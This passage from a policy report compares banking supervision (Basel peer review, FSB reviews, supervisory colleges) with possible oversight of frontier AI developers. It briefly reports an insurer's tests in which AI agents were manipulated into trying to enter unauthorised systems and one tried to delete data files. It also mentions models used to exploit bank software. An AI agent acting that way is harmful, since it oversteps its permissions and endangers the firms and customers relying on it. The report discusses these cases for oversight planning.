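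Six days after the American report, the Committee published a revised securitisation standard that included a similar formula for countries that don't allow the use of ratings. This closed some of the gap by bringing the standard closer to the American rules. In July 2015, American regulators also corrected parts of their rules for the largest banks, partly to bring those rules closer to the Basel text.

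The EU's main gaps have lasted much longer. The credit rating agency Fitch warned that the EU would have to amend its legislation to close all the serious ones, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). The Parliament and the member states amended it when they adopted the last part of Basel III, but they kept the exemption for derivatives. The Bundesbank's *The EU banking package* reports that they also left the discount for small firms unchanged.

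*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, noted that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had been found compliant, although that is a generous description of the American grade. Peer review can hardly embarrass a jurisdiction more than by making it the only one to fail publicly. That wasn't enough to make European legislators raise the cost of loans to small businesses, because the owners of those businesses are a large group of voters who don't care about Basel grades.

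### The programme's record

According to the dates in the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025), by December 2025 the Committee had reviewed 19 sets of national rules on capital, 18 on short-term liquidity, 19 on stable funding and 19 on large exposures (limits on how much a bank may lend to one borrower). Five reviews of the rules for systemically important banks bring the total to 80, excluding preliminary reports and follow-ups. The last review in those rounds covered Britain, which the Basel Committee (2025) found largely compliant on both stable funding and large exposures.

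The next round covers the leverage ratio and the risk-weighting rules agreed in 2017. South Korea announced in October 2026 that it had received the top grade on the leverage ratio, in a group with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026) shows the programme working as intended. During the review, the Korean supervisor amended the detailed rules that the assessors found wanting, and every component was rated compliant. The headline presented the result as Korea doing better than Britain and Canada.

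The Committee says that many assessed countries have changed their rules in response to its findings, but it isn't a neutral judge of its own programme, and it is hard to know how many would have made the changes anyway. The cases of Korea and the EU suggest that peer review helps when a regulator can bring national rules into line with the Basel standard on its own, but does little when legislators departed from the standard on purpose.

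Peer review is also slow. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) schedules the reports on American and EU risk-weighting rules for the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after the agreement. China's report is due later that year. Russia, whose central bank can't currently attend meetings, has no date.

Any member without final risk-weighting rules on 1 January 2028 will face a new penalty for delay, a temporary non-compliant grade. The United States would avoid this if the Federal Reserve's vote in December leads to final rules. The EU could be marked down for its market risk multiplier, which is due to still be in force on that date, because assessors treat extra transitional relief as a gap.

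### Silicon Valley Bank

RCAP assessors compare a country's rules with the Basel standards. They don't check whether banks obey the national rules, whether supervisors enforce them, or whether a particular bank has enough capital. Silicon Valley Bank, which was based in California and had about $209 billion of assets, is a good test of how much these assessments leave out.

Most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology companies, and nearly all of their deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

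The Basel liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals it would face in thirty days of stress. The Basel Committee reviewed the American version in July 2017 and graded it compliant. The next year Congress raised the size at which banks had to meet stricter rules, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve exempted most banks of between $100 billion and $250 billion from the ratio. Silicon Valley Bank grew into that range and never had to meet the ratio.

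According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Michael Barr, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the liquid assets required under the earlier rules in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. The exemption therefore mattered, yet the United States still had the Committee's top grade for liquidity when the bank failed. The Committee's next report on American liquidity rules, about stable funding, came out four months later.

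More frequent reviews might have helped less than one would hope. The Basel standards are for internationally active banks, and American regulators could fairly argue that Silicon Valley Bank wasn't one they had promised to cover. The 60% sample also starts from the banks subject to the standard, so a bank that a country exempts drops out, though assessors may add it back. The question of which banks to cover will come up again, because the American draft of March 2026 would apply its version of the final Basel III rules to banks that generally have at least $700 billion of assets or a lot of business abroad, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

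Full compliance might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank either. The liquidity standard generally assumes that companies withdraw 40% of ordinary uninsured deposits over thirty days. The bank's customers tried to withdraw about four-fifths of all its deposits in two days. The best argument for the rule is that it would have forced the bank to deal with its problems months earlier, when it could still have sold assets or raised capital calmly.

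Supervision failed as well. Barr's review found that the bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and that the supervisors had been slow to make it act on them. An assessor who read only the rules would not have seen this. In banking, IMF and World Bank assessments partly fill this gap, and the FSB runs its own peer reviews, but an AI programme that copied only RCAP would start without either kind of review.

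### The AI rules that assessors could compare

Four sets of rules would be worth comparing first, two of them from American states.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show this another way. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

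California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It creates an office to oversee AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks.

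China's main binding rules date from 2023 and cover generative AI services for the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard describes the testing, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and covers prohibited political content at length. China also has a non-binding AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, that discusses weapons and loss of control.

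| | EU (Act and code) | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Models above 10²⁶; main duties for large developers | Much as in California | Services for the public, regardless of compute |
| Safety framework | Goes to the regulator | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | No binding equivalent |
| Before release | Report to the regulator | Public report | Public report | Security assessment and registration |
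| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Within hours, under general cybersecurity rules |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict or recall it | None in this law | None in this law | Authorities can withhold registration |

China has the strictest controls before release but the fewest binding rules on the dangers that most advocates of a Basel-style system for AI worry about. A single grade would hide this difference, which is a good reason to grade each component separately.

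A table like this can also mislead, which is why RCAP assessors read the rules line by line. California appears to give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the EU's code gives them 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. But the Californian definition counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so if nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would have no duty under that provision to tell the state. This difference in definitions matters much more than the ten-day difference in deadlines.

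### An assessment programme for AI

Assessors could compare five components now: which developers and models the rules cover, what a safety framework must contain, what a developer must report before release, how it must report incidents, and how it must protect its weights. They couldn't yet grade the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, because testers have no common way to measure it.

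Reviewers would also need an agreed standard to compare national rules with. RCAP assessors work from a text that every assessed country helped to write, but nothing similar exists for frontier AI. The Seoul commitments apply to companies rather than governments, China is outside the Hiroshima code, and using the EU's rules as the standard would favor the EU and deter other governments from taking part. Governments would first have to agree on a page or two of minimum duties. Until they did, a team could publish a comparison of what each government requires but couldn't fairly grade any of them. Even an ungraded comparison would probably be worth the few salaries it cost, since a California legislator might not know how narrow the state's definition of an incident is.

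RCAP's handbook allows one team to review a single component of the rules in several jurisdictions at once, which would suit AI better than a year-long assessment of every component. Four assessors could compare the rules on incident reporting in the EU, California, New York and China in perhaps three months, then move on to the security of model weights.

Assessors would be hard to find. AI security institutes have testers but few people who have written or enforced rules. The EU's AI Office has both kinds of staff. South Korea is another possible source, because its AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. The OECD could provide a secretariat, since it already runs the reporting under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

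The Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) can draw on officials who work under 20 different rule books, so it can easily find six who have no stake in the result. Because there are only a handful of AI rule books, European officials would assess American laws and then wait for Americans to assess theirs. They might be lenient with one another or retaliate for harsh assessments.

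The United States poses an extra problem because its frontier rules are state laws. Federal officials would normally represent the country abroad, but they don't enforce these laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Inviting officials from California and New York directly would make more sense, if the federal government allowed it.

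The materiality test needs the most rethinking, because there is no ratio to recalculate. Assessors could instead apply each set of national rules to the frontier models of the past two years and determine which models the rules would have covered, which tests a developer could have skipped, and when the regulator would have learned of each known incident.

Suppose a country's developers have released 20 advanced models, of which the agreed standard covers 18 and the national law covers 12. Judged as a bank sample would be, the law misses a third of the models it should cover. But if five of the six missing models are weak and the sixth could help a novice make a pathogen, nearly all the danger comes from the sixth. Assessors would do better to judge a gap by the most dangerous model it leaves out than by a share or an average. For the same reason, a sample covering 60% of the market would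 be far too small. The team should look at every developer near the frontier, including those the law exempts because their revenue is too low, or it would repeat the mistake of overlooking Silicon Valley Bank.

Some gaps would look small on this test. For example, if one country requires a framework to be public and another accepts a confidential copy, regulators in both countries can still read it. The gap in the stolen-model case would look severe, because nobody can recall the copy and each day without a warning gives the thief more time to use it.

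Developers would have to supply some of the evidence, such as how much compute they used and when they discovered incidents. Banks supply evidence because their supervisor can compel them to, and an AI regulator would need the same legal power before it could answer a foreign team's questions. RCAP assessors sign a confidentiality agreement with the country they review. An AI regulator would also have to decide how much to show officials from a rival state, who might learn more from a developer's account of its security than from any published rule.

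## The Financial Stability Board's reviews and its work on AI

RCAP covers only the rules for banks, but some of the worst trouble in 2008 began outside banks. AIG, an American insurer, had sold more protection against losses on mortgage bonds than it could honor, and the US government had to rescue it. Investors also pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of money market funds, which many had treated like bank accounts. Bank supervisors had little authority over AIG or the funds.

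The FSB covers all of finance, including insurers, investment funds, derivatives and crypto-assets. It leaves most of the detailed standards to the Basel Committee for banks and to similar specialist bodies for insurance and securities markets. In 2011 the G20's leaders endorsed a framework that divides the monitoring among them, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). The FSB writes a few standards itself, such as the minimum funding that the most important global banks should have available to absorb losses if they fail.

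Unlike the Basel Committee, the FSB reports to the G20, and the country that holds the G20 presidency can ask it for specific work. South Africa asked in 2025 for a review of the FSB's own monitoring, and the United States asked in 2026 for a report on AI. This arrangement gives the FSB direct access to finance ministers, who can propose a law or find money for a regulator. It also makes the FSB's agenda depend partly on which country holds the presidency that year.

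### What members promise

The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, but its members commit to implementing international financial standards, letting the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems about every five years, publishing how well they meet the standards, and undergoing peer review. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes the peer reviews as an obligation of membership. The idea is that large economies should go first if they want smaller ones to follow.

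The FSB also tries to influence countries that have made no commitments to it. It meets with about 70 of them through six regional groups, and in 2011 it publicly named Libya and Venezuela for refusing to engage with it on supervisory cooperation.

A country review normally starts two or three years after an IMF assessment, so that reviewers can check what the country has done about the IMF's advice. It concentrates on a few topics. The country's authorities answer a questionnaire, and a team of officials from other members studies the answers and asks for more detail. A standing committee of FSB members discusses the draft, the Plenary approves it, and the FSB publishes it. The reviewers make recommendations but, unlike RCAP assessors, do not grade the country.

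In a thematic review, the team sends questions on one subject to many countries at once and compares their answers. This quickly shows where countries differ, but a team comparing dozens of countries can't spend long on why any one of them fell behind.

### A country review: Switzerland

In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse so fast that the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take it over. The authorities had spent years preparing a plan to close or restructure such a bank without a public rescue, as the FSB's standards recommend. Instead of using that plan, they supported the takeover with emergency legislation and a large state guarantee.

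In February 2024, the FSB published its review of Switzerland's rules for banks that are too big to fail. The reviewers wanted FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, to have more resources and stronger powers to intervene early. They also wanted Switzerland to finish creating a permanent public backstop, which would provide temporary government-backed loans to a big bank while the authorities restructure it.

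That April the Swiss government proposed a package that included stronger powers for FINMA. In June 2025 it went further, proposing that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital. UBS fought the plan, which the government expected to require about $26 billion more capital at the parent bank.

How much the FSB contributed to this is unclear. The Swiss government had proposed the permanent backstop before the review came out, and the collapse of the country's second-largest bank was a much stronger reason for reform than the review. The FSB had last reviewed Switzerland in 2012. Reviews twelve years apart can help a country learn from a failure, but would come in time to prevent one only by chance.

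In a thematic review published in October 2026, the FSB again found gaps in how members had implemented backstops (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

### A thematic review: crypto-assets

Crypto-assets are a closer comparison for AI than bank capital is. The crypto industry is young, its firms can relocate easily, and many countries had no regulator for it when the FSB began its work. In July 2023 the FSB issued recommendations to governments on regulating crypto businesses and stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

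A little over two years later, the FSB reviewed what governments had done. The review covered 37 jurisdictions, including some non-members, according to CoinGeek. The FSB (2025) found significant gaps and warned that uneven rules create opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, in which a business bases itself wherever the rules are loosest.

Uneven rules can hurt the strict country too. Suppose a company issues identical coins worth $6 billion in each of two countries. The strict country makes it back the coins issued there with $6 billion of cash and government bonds, while the lax one lets it use risky loans. In a panic, the holders of all $12 billion have good reason to redeem their coins in the strict country, where the safe reserves would cover only half of them.

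The main follow-up so far is a modest note on stablecoins that the FSB sent the G20 in October 2026. According to Basar, the note proposes better monitoring of cross-border dangers and more help with implementing the 2023 recommendations, which the FSB was still encouraging governments to adopt more than three years after issuing them.

The review's method would suit AI better than its result might suggest, because the method doesn't need a common measure like the capital ratio and can include countries that didn't help write the recommendations.

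### The Quarles review

By 2025 some governments feared that countries were losing interest in the reforms they had agreed after the financial crisis. When South Africa asked for a review of 15 years of monitoring, the FSB chose an outside chair, Randal Quarles. He had previously chaired the FSB, and he was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision when it loosened its rules by granting the liquidity exemption that later covered Silicon Valley Bank. Four senior officials worked with him, including Hernández de Cos, who by then ran the BIS.

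The interim report of October 2025 sets out how far countries had got with each of the main reforms:

| Reform | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Derivatives markets | Largely complete; the remaining countries have a small share of trading |
| Pay at financial firms | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Closing large failing firms without a taxpayer rescue | Significant progress, but gaps in funding and legal powers |
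| Investment funds | Uneven, especially for funds whose investors can withdraw faster than the fund can sell its assets |
| Basel III | Incomplete after nearly two decades |

Quarles concluded that there was much progress but also "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The FSB and the specialist bodies had monitored the reforms throughout, so a lack of monitoring can't fully explain the trend. The interim report included the remark "We should ask ourselves why" but left the reasons for later.

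One possible reason, shown in the table, is that a few financial centres handle most derivatives trading. Once their governments supported the reform, they could complete most of it themselves. This fits Drezner's view that the largest markets decide which global rules take hold.

Quarles also suggested judging the reforms by how often governments and central banks have to step in to save the financial system. This is a better test than counting adopted rules, because a country can adopt rules without enforcing them. By this test the record is mixed at best. Central banks intervened on a huge scale in March 2020, when investors rushed to withdraw from funds, and authorities had to act again for Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023. Nobody can say how many more rescues there would have been without the reforms.

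Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has chaired the FSB since July 2025. Bailey (2025), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, said that the FSB would shift its focus from making new policy to monitoring and helping countries carry out what they had already agreed. According to Basar, the follow-up review in October 2026 assessed how far the FSB's way of designing policies helps countries to implement them.

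Peer review has worked best where regulators could make the change themselves, so the designers of an AI standard could ask each government at the start which official would adopt it and under what law.

### From AI in banks to frontier models

The FSB first studied AI in 2017 and for years focused mainly on how financial firms use it. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring this use (FSB, 2025). They lacked data and common definitions, and worried about the industry's dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and trained models. If ten banks use the same model to check payments for fraud and it stops working, all ten may have to hold up payments at the same time. The FSB suggested ways to measure how essential a supplier is, how many firms depend on it and how easily they could replace it.

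Anthropic's Mythos made the problem more urgent in April 2026. Regulators feared that others could use models with its abilities to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' software, possibly with little human involvement. Claims Journal reported that the FSB was gathering what its members knew about the model to share more widely. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, said there was no immediate crisis but that officials had "work to do".

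They also discussed unequal access to Mythos. Few institutions outside the United States could use it, and some officials worried that this put their financial systems at a disadvantage. Banks without access to such a model can't use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software, so they have to wait for others to report them and risk criminals finding them first.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, admitted that central banks "were surprised this Spring". She said the length of software tasks that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and might now be doubling even faster.

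### The twelve practices

On 10 June the FSB published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI and asked for comments by 22 July. It published the final version on 15 October. Four months is very quick for an international body, but on Breeden's figures for 2024, the length of the tasks AI can do would double in that time.

Four of the practices concern how a firm organises itself, such as making someone clearly responsible for AI. Six cover how it chooses, tests and supervises particular systems. The last two deal with cybersecurity and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. After the consultation,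 the FSB added material on agents and more on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

The practices are not binding. The Financial Stability Board said in June that it did not intend them as an international standard and had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks. The practices are advice for the boards and managers of firms that use AI, and include no direct recommendations for the companies that build it. They also do not address whether a model should be on the market.

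The FSB's sound practices may still have some effect on AI developers. Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). If a supervisor asks a bank how it checks its AI supplier, the bank will ask the supplier for test results and a plan for outages. A developer that wants banks as customers then has a reason to provide them, even if no international body orders it to.

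This route works for the risks a bank takes on by using a model, but it does very little about a criminal who uses the same model to attack the bank. Even if the bank followed all 12 practices, or stopped using AI altogether, the criminal would still have the model. Better defences would help, but only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can decide who gets access to the model.

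### Bailey's letters

Bailey raised this larger problem in a two-page letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes Bailey's warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". His two previous letters focused on other subjects, including private credit and the conflict in the Middle East, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

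He advised financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for an attack that disrupts many firms at once, and to be able to rebuild their systems and data from scratch. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares such an attack with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite a financial institution's records and repairs take years. Customers who no longer trust their account balances may all try to withdraw their money, so a cyberattack could cause a run even on a bank that had made no bad loans.

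Bailey also wrote that many countries lacked safeguards on the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and he called for coordinated measures to close the gaps. This went well beyond finance and the FSB's ordinary work. He separately warned that heavy borrowing by investors, combined with high share prices and optimism about AI, could make a market fall worse, which is a usual subject for the FSB.

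In his October letter, Bailey presented the finished practices to the G20 and again listed AI among the main risks, alongside volatile government bond markets and private credit. According to Basar, the FSB expects the safe adoption of AI across the financial system to remain an important part of its work in 2027. Adoption within finance is the part of the problem over which the FSB's members have legal power.

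### Warning without authority

A warning from Bailey probably carries more weight with finance ministers than one from a developer or a campaign group, because central bankers have no AI model to sell and can describe the danger in terms ministers already understand. The FSB could also discuss Mythos at a regular meeting soon after it appeared. A new AI body would have needed years to build the same access to governments.

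But most countries don't put their finance ministry in charge of AI, so Bailey was asking his readers to persuade their colleagues. The FSB also can't easily follow up. When governments were slow to act on crypto, it could hold them to recommendations they had helped write. No such recommendations exist for the release of AI models, and the FSB's members would have trouble promising to carry them out. Securities regulators and finance ministries could claim authority over crypto businesses because those businesses handle customers' money, but they have no similar claim over a laboratory that trains a model.

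The FSB's mandate would also give it a narrow view of AI. It has good reason to study cyberattacks on banks and dependence on a few suppliers, but it would consider a model that helps someone make a pathogen mainly for its effect on markets. By the time markets were affected, people would face much more serious harm than financial losses. This is a good argument for a separate organisation, such as the proposed Geotechnology Stability Board, rather than a larger role for the FSB.

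Even a separate organisation would face the problem the FSB had in April, when the FSB could share only what its members knew about Mythos, and much of that depended on what Anthropic had chosen to tell them. When FSB members worry about a bank, the bank's home supervisor can demand its records and pass on what the others need to know. No authority had a comparable duty to examine Mythos and report to the others.

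## Supervisory colleges for firms that cross borders

Bank supervisors share such information under rules that the Basel Committee began writing in its first year. The committee had to rewrite them twice, each time after gaps between national supervisors left a bank without adequate supervision. The rules distinguish a bank's home authority, which supervises it in the country where it is based, from its host authorities, which supervise its operations elsewhere. If a Canadian bank opens an office in Tokyo, the Canadian supervisor is its home authority and the Japanese supervisor is a host authority.

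### The Concordat

The Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975) was the first version of what became known as the Concordat. It called for home and host authorities to share responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign offices and to leave no office unsupervised.

The 1982 collapse of Banco Ambrosiano of Milan showed that part of a bank could escape supervision. The bank had done much of its foreign borrowing through a holding company in Luxembourg. Luxembourg did not regard the company as a bank, and the Italian authorities did not consider themselves responsible for it.

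The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the 1975 text. The new version added consolidated supervision, in which the home authority examines all of a bank's business worldwide. How the two authorities divide the rest of the work depends mainly on whether the foreign office is a branch or a subsidiary:

| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
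| Legal status | Part of the parent bank | Separate company under the host's law |
| Solvency | Mainly the home authority | Both |
| Liquidity | Host first, with the home authority watching the whole bank | Mainly the host |
| Foreign exchange positions | Both | Both |

A branch can't become insolvent on its own. If a bank has 10 million of capital and its Tokyo branch loses 12 million, the whole bank is insolvent, so the home authority has to watch the branch's loans. A subsidiary has its own capital and can fail while its parent survives.

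Each authority should also tell the other about serious problems. A host authority that thinks the home authority supervises a bank poorly should discourage or prohibit the bank from operating there, or attach conditions. But these were only recommendations, and they assumed that every bank had a home authority willing to supervise it.

### BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was legally based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran its business from London. The Bank of England treated it as a foreign bank and therefore mainly Luxembourg's responsibility. Luxembourg pointed out that 98% of the group's activities lay outside its jurisdiction.

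*The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on BCCI by US senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes how the authorities tried to avoid taking charge of its supervision. In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England its lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, who negotiated the US–UK capital standard for the Bank, later explained to Parliament that "you become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

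That December the Bank's examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One wrote that the real head office was clearly there, managing $15 billion of assets. He proposed giving BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its head-office staff elsewhere.

Luxembourg then pressed for a college, a standing group of BCCI's supervisors. The college first met in April 1988, with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland. The supervisors discussed BCCI's largest loans but did not examine them in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. Many of the loans were secured on shares in an American bank that BCCI secretly owned. The Federal Reserve would have seen at once what that meant, because the American bank's buyers had assured it that BCCI was not behind them. The college discussed inviting more authorities, perhaps including American ones, but a senior BCCI executive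 objected that a larger group would be unmanageable.

In April 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England that some of its transactions were false and deceitful. The Bank tried to save BCCI with money from Abu Dhabi and agreed to let BCCI move its headquarters and records there. The Bank also withheld information about BCCI's loans that the Federal Reserve had requested. According to the Senate report, this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. Supervisors closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, when it had about a million depositors.

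The official British inquiry, under Lord Justice Bingham, was less harsh. The government's summary in Hansard (1992) reports that he found no bad faith or cover-up, but agreed that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long. The two accounts differ more on motives than on what went wrong. BCCI had a college, and the auditors gave its members real warnings, but no member considered itself responsible for the whole bank.

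### The 1992 minimum standards

A year after BCCI closed, the Committee turned parts of the Concordat into rules that members expected one another to observe. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) has four:

1. Every international bank has a home authority capable of supervising its worldwide business.
2. A bank needs the consent of both the home and the host authority before it opens abroad.
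3. Home authorities have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of these conditions missing can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth standard gives countries a reason to meet the others, because a country's banks can lose access to foreign markets if it supervises them badly. A host country may still admit such a bank, but it must then supervise the local business itself. In 1991, Congress had already barred foreign banks from entering the United States unless they were under consolidated supervision at home.

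The Committee failed to set a minimum standard for sharing information. It concluded that what supervisors could tell one another still varied from case to case, and asked only for their best efforts. In 1994, *International Banking*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described coordination between national supervisors as purely voluntary.

### How a college works now

Most large international banks now have a supervisory college. The home authority leads it and chooses the members. Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), that authority should consider how much each country matters to the bank and how much the bank matters to each country. The second consideration helps small countries, since an office with 2% of a group's assets might still be the biggest bank in its host country.

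Supervisors tend to share less as a college grows, so some banks have both a core college, where a few important authorities exchange detailed information, and a universal college, where many more receive a general picture. Members of the largest banks' core colleges should meet in person at least once a year and stay in contact between meetings.

Members of a college exchange risk assessments, stress-test results, the bank's capital plans, inspection findings and news of penalties. They sometimes inspect the bank together. A college generally makes no decisions, and each authority keeps its own legal duties, but EU law provides for joint decisions on a bank's capital and liquidity.

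Supervisors usually set out the confidentiality terms in a memorandum between two authorities. The receiving authority may use confidential information only for lawful supervision. It should get the sender's agreement before passing anything on, and must warn the sender if the law requires it to disclose the information. The memorandum isn't necessarily legally binding, and it can't override national secrecy laws.

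The largest banks also have a crisis management group. The college deals with a bank that is operating normally, while the crisis management group plans for its failure and takes over as failure approaches. It therefore includes the authorities that would close or restructure the bank, along with central banks and finance ministries. The Committee admits it isn't always clear when one group should hand over to the other.

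### Fortis and Iceland

Governments set up crisis management groups because the failures of 2008 showed that good relations between supervisors did not settle who would pay for a rescue. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer with a large business in Luxembourg, had overstretched itself to buy part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. By late September 2008 it was losing funding fast. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion, each investing in the part of the bank in its own country.

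The agreement lasted less than a week. On 3 October the Dutch state bought the Dutch operations for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over most of the rest of the bank and arranged to sell a majority of it to France's BNP Paribas.

Belgian and Dutch supervisors had cooperated and shared information on Fortis for years, but the Basel Committee's later review of cross-border failures found that they still assessed the group's condition differently and disagreed about how urgent the situation was. Nobody had authority over the whole group, and when it needed public money, each country's ministers answered to their own taxpayers.

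Landsbanki, one of three big Icelandic banks that failed that October, had attracted more than 300,000 British savers and over 100,000 Dutch ones with an internet account called Icesave. It took their deposits through branches, so Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank's solvency, and Iceland's deposit insurance scheme covered roughly the first €20,000 per saver. But the three banks had assets around ten times Iceland's annual output, far more than the country could guarantee.

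Iceland moved domestic deposits into new state-owned banks and left the foreign ones in the failed bank, Landsbanki. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets. The British and Dutch governments compensated savers and then tried to recover the money from Iceland, whose voters twice rejected repayment terms. Landsbanki's estate eventually covered the claims.

British supervisors had pressed Landsbanki for months to move Icesave into a British subsidiary. They had enough information to worry but could not force the move. Iceland, which had the authority, lacked the money to cover the deposits. Icesave is the closest of these cases to an AI service, because a foreign company reached hundreds of thousands of people over the internet with very little local presence.

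### Credit Suisse

The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 is a harder test because its supervisors had prepared thoroughly. Swiss, American and British authorities had met for years in its crisis management group. Switzerland chose a takeover by UBS over the planned rescue, which would have turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into shares so that investors rather than taxpayers paid for its recovery. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

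The FSB reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. Cooperation within the group had gone well, but the FSB wanted authorities to communicate better with countries outside it. Information reached the main hosts, a clear improvement on BCCI. But Switzerland kept its authority, and the other members could not make it follow the plan they had helped prepare.

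Authority also doesn't help much if nobody uses it in time. FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA used many of its powers over the years but never the strongest.

### A college for one American developer

Suppose governments set up a college for OpenAI, with the United States as home and Britain, the EU and Japan as hosts. The obvious home authority is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the AI security institutes. CAISI tests models by agreement with developers and can't compel OpenAI to hand over its records or stop a test, so it would fail the first of the 1992 standards. Congress would have to give it those powers or create an authority that had them.

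The host authorities would also have unequal powers. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Britain's AI Security Institute has experienced testers but relies on voluntary access. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give advice, but sets no penalties. In a college for AI firms, a host would have the most power over the firm as a whole, a position the home authority normally holds in banking.

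The college should be small, with a wider group for countries such as Canada and South Korea. Its members would need to know:

- what OpenAI is about to train, test and release, and when;
- which dangerous abilities its tests have found, and how hard the testers looked;
- which safety and security problems remain open, and by what date OpenAI has promised to fix them;
- what has gone wrong, including during internal tests;
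- which hospitals, banks and public services depend on its models.

They wouldn't normally need the weights or instructions for carrying out an attack, so OpenAI could keep those to itself.

State secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than commercial secrecy. If American officials classified a finding about weapons or cyberattacks, CAISI might be unable to share it with Japan or the EU, though Britain might learn of it through intelligence channels. Classifying only the content of the finding, and not its existence, would partly help. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for developers' decision records. A college could do the same by telling every member that a serious finding exists, how severe it is and whether OpenAI has dealt with it.

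Hosts would also lack the licensing power that makes the 1992 standards work. A foreign bank generally needs the host's permission to open a branch, and the host can refuse. Someone in Osaka can use an American model through a browser whether or not its developer has a licensed company in Japan. The EU requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there, which gives officials a contact, but the representative can't shut down a model running in Texas. To keep a model out, a host would have to act against the service itself, its business customers or the cloud companies that supply it. It would have even less power over a model that OpenAI used only internally.

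The college would also need a crisis group that includes cybersecurity agencies. The group would agree in advance who can shut a model down, how to warn possible victims and how essential services would manage without the model. The handover from the college to the crisis group should be automatic, to avoid the ambiguity in banking about when it happens. For example, the crisis group could take over whenever an AI agent enters an outside system without permission.

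### Institute testing and evaluators inside the company

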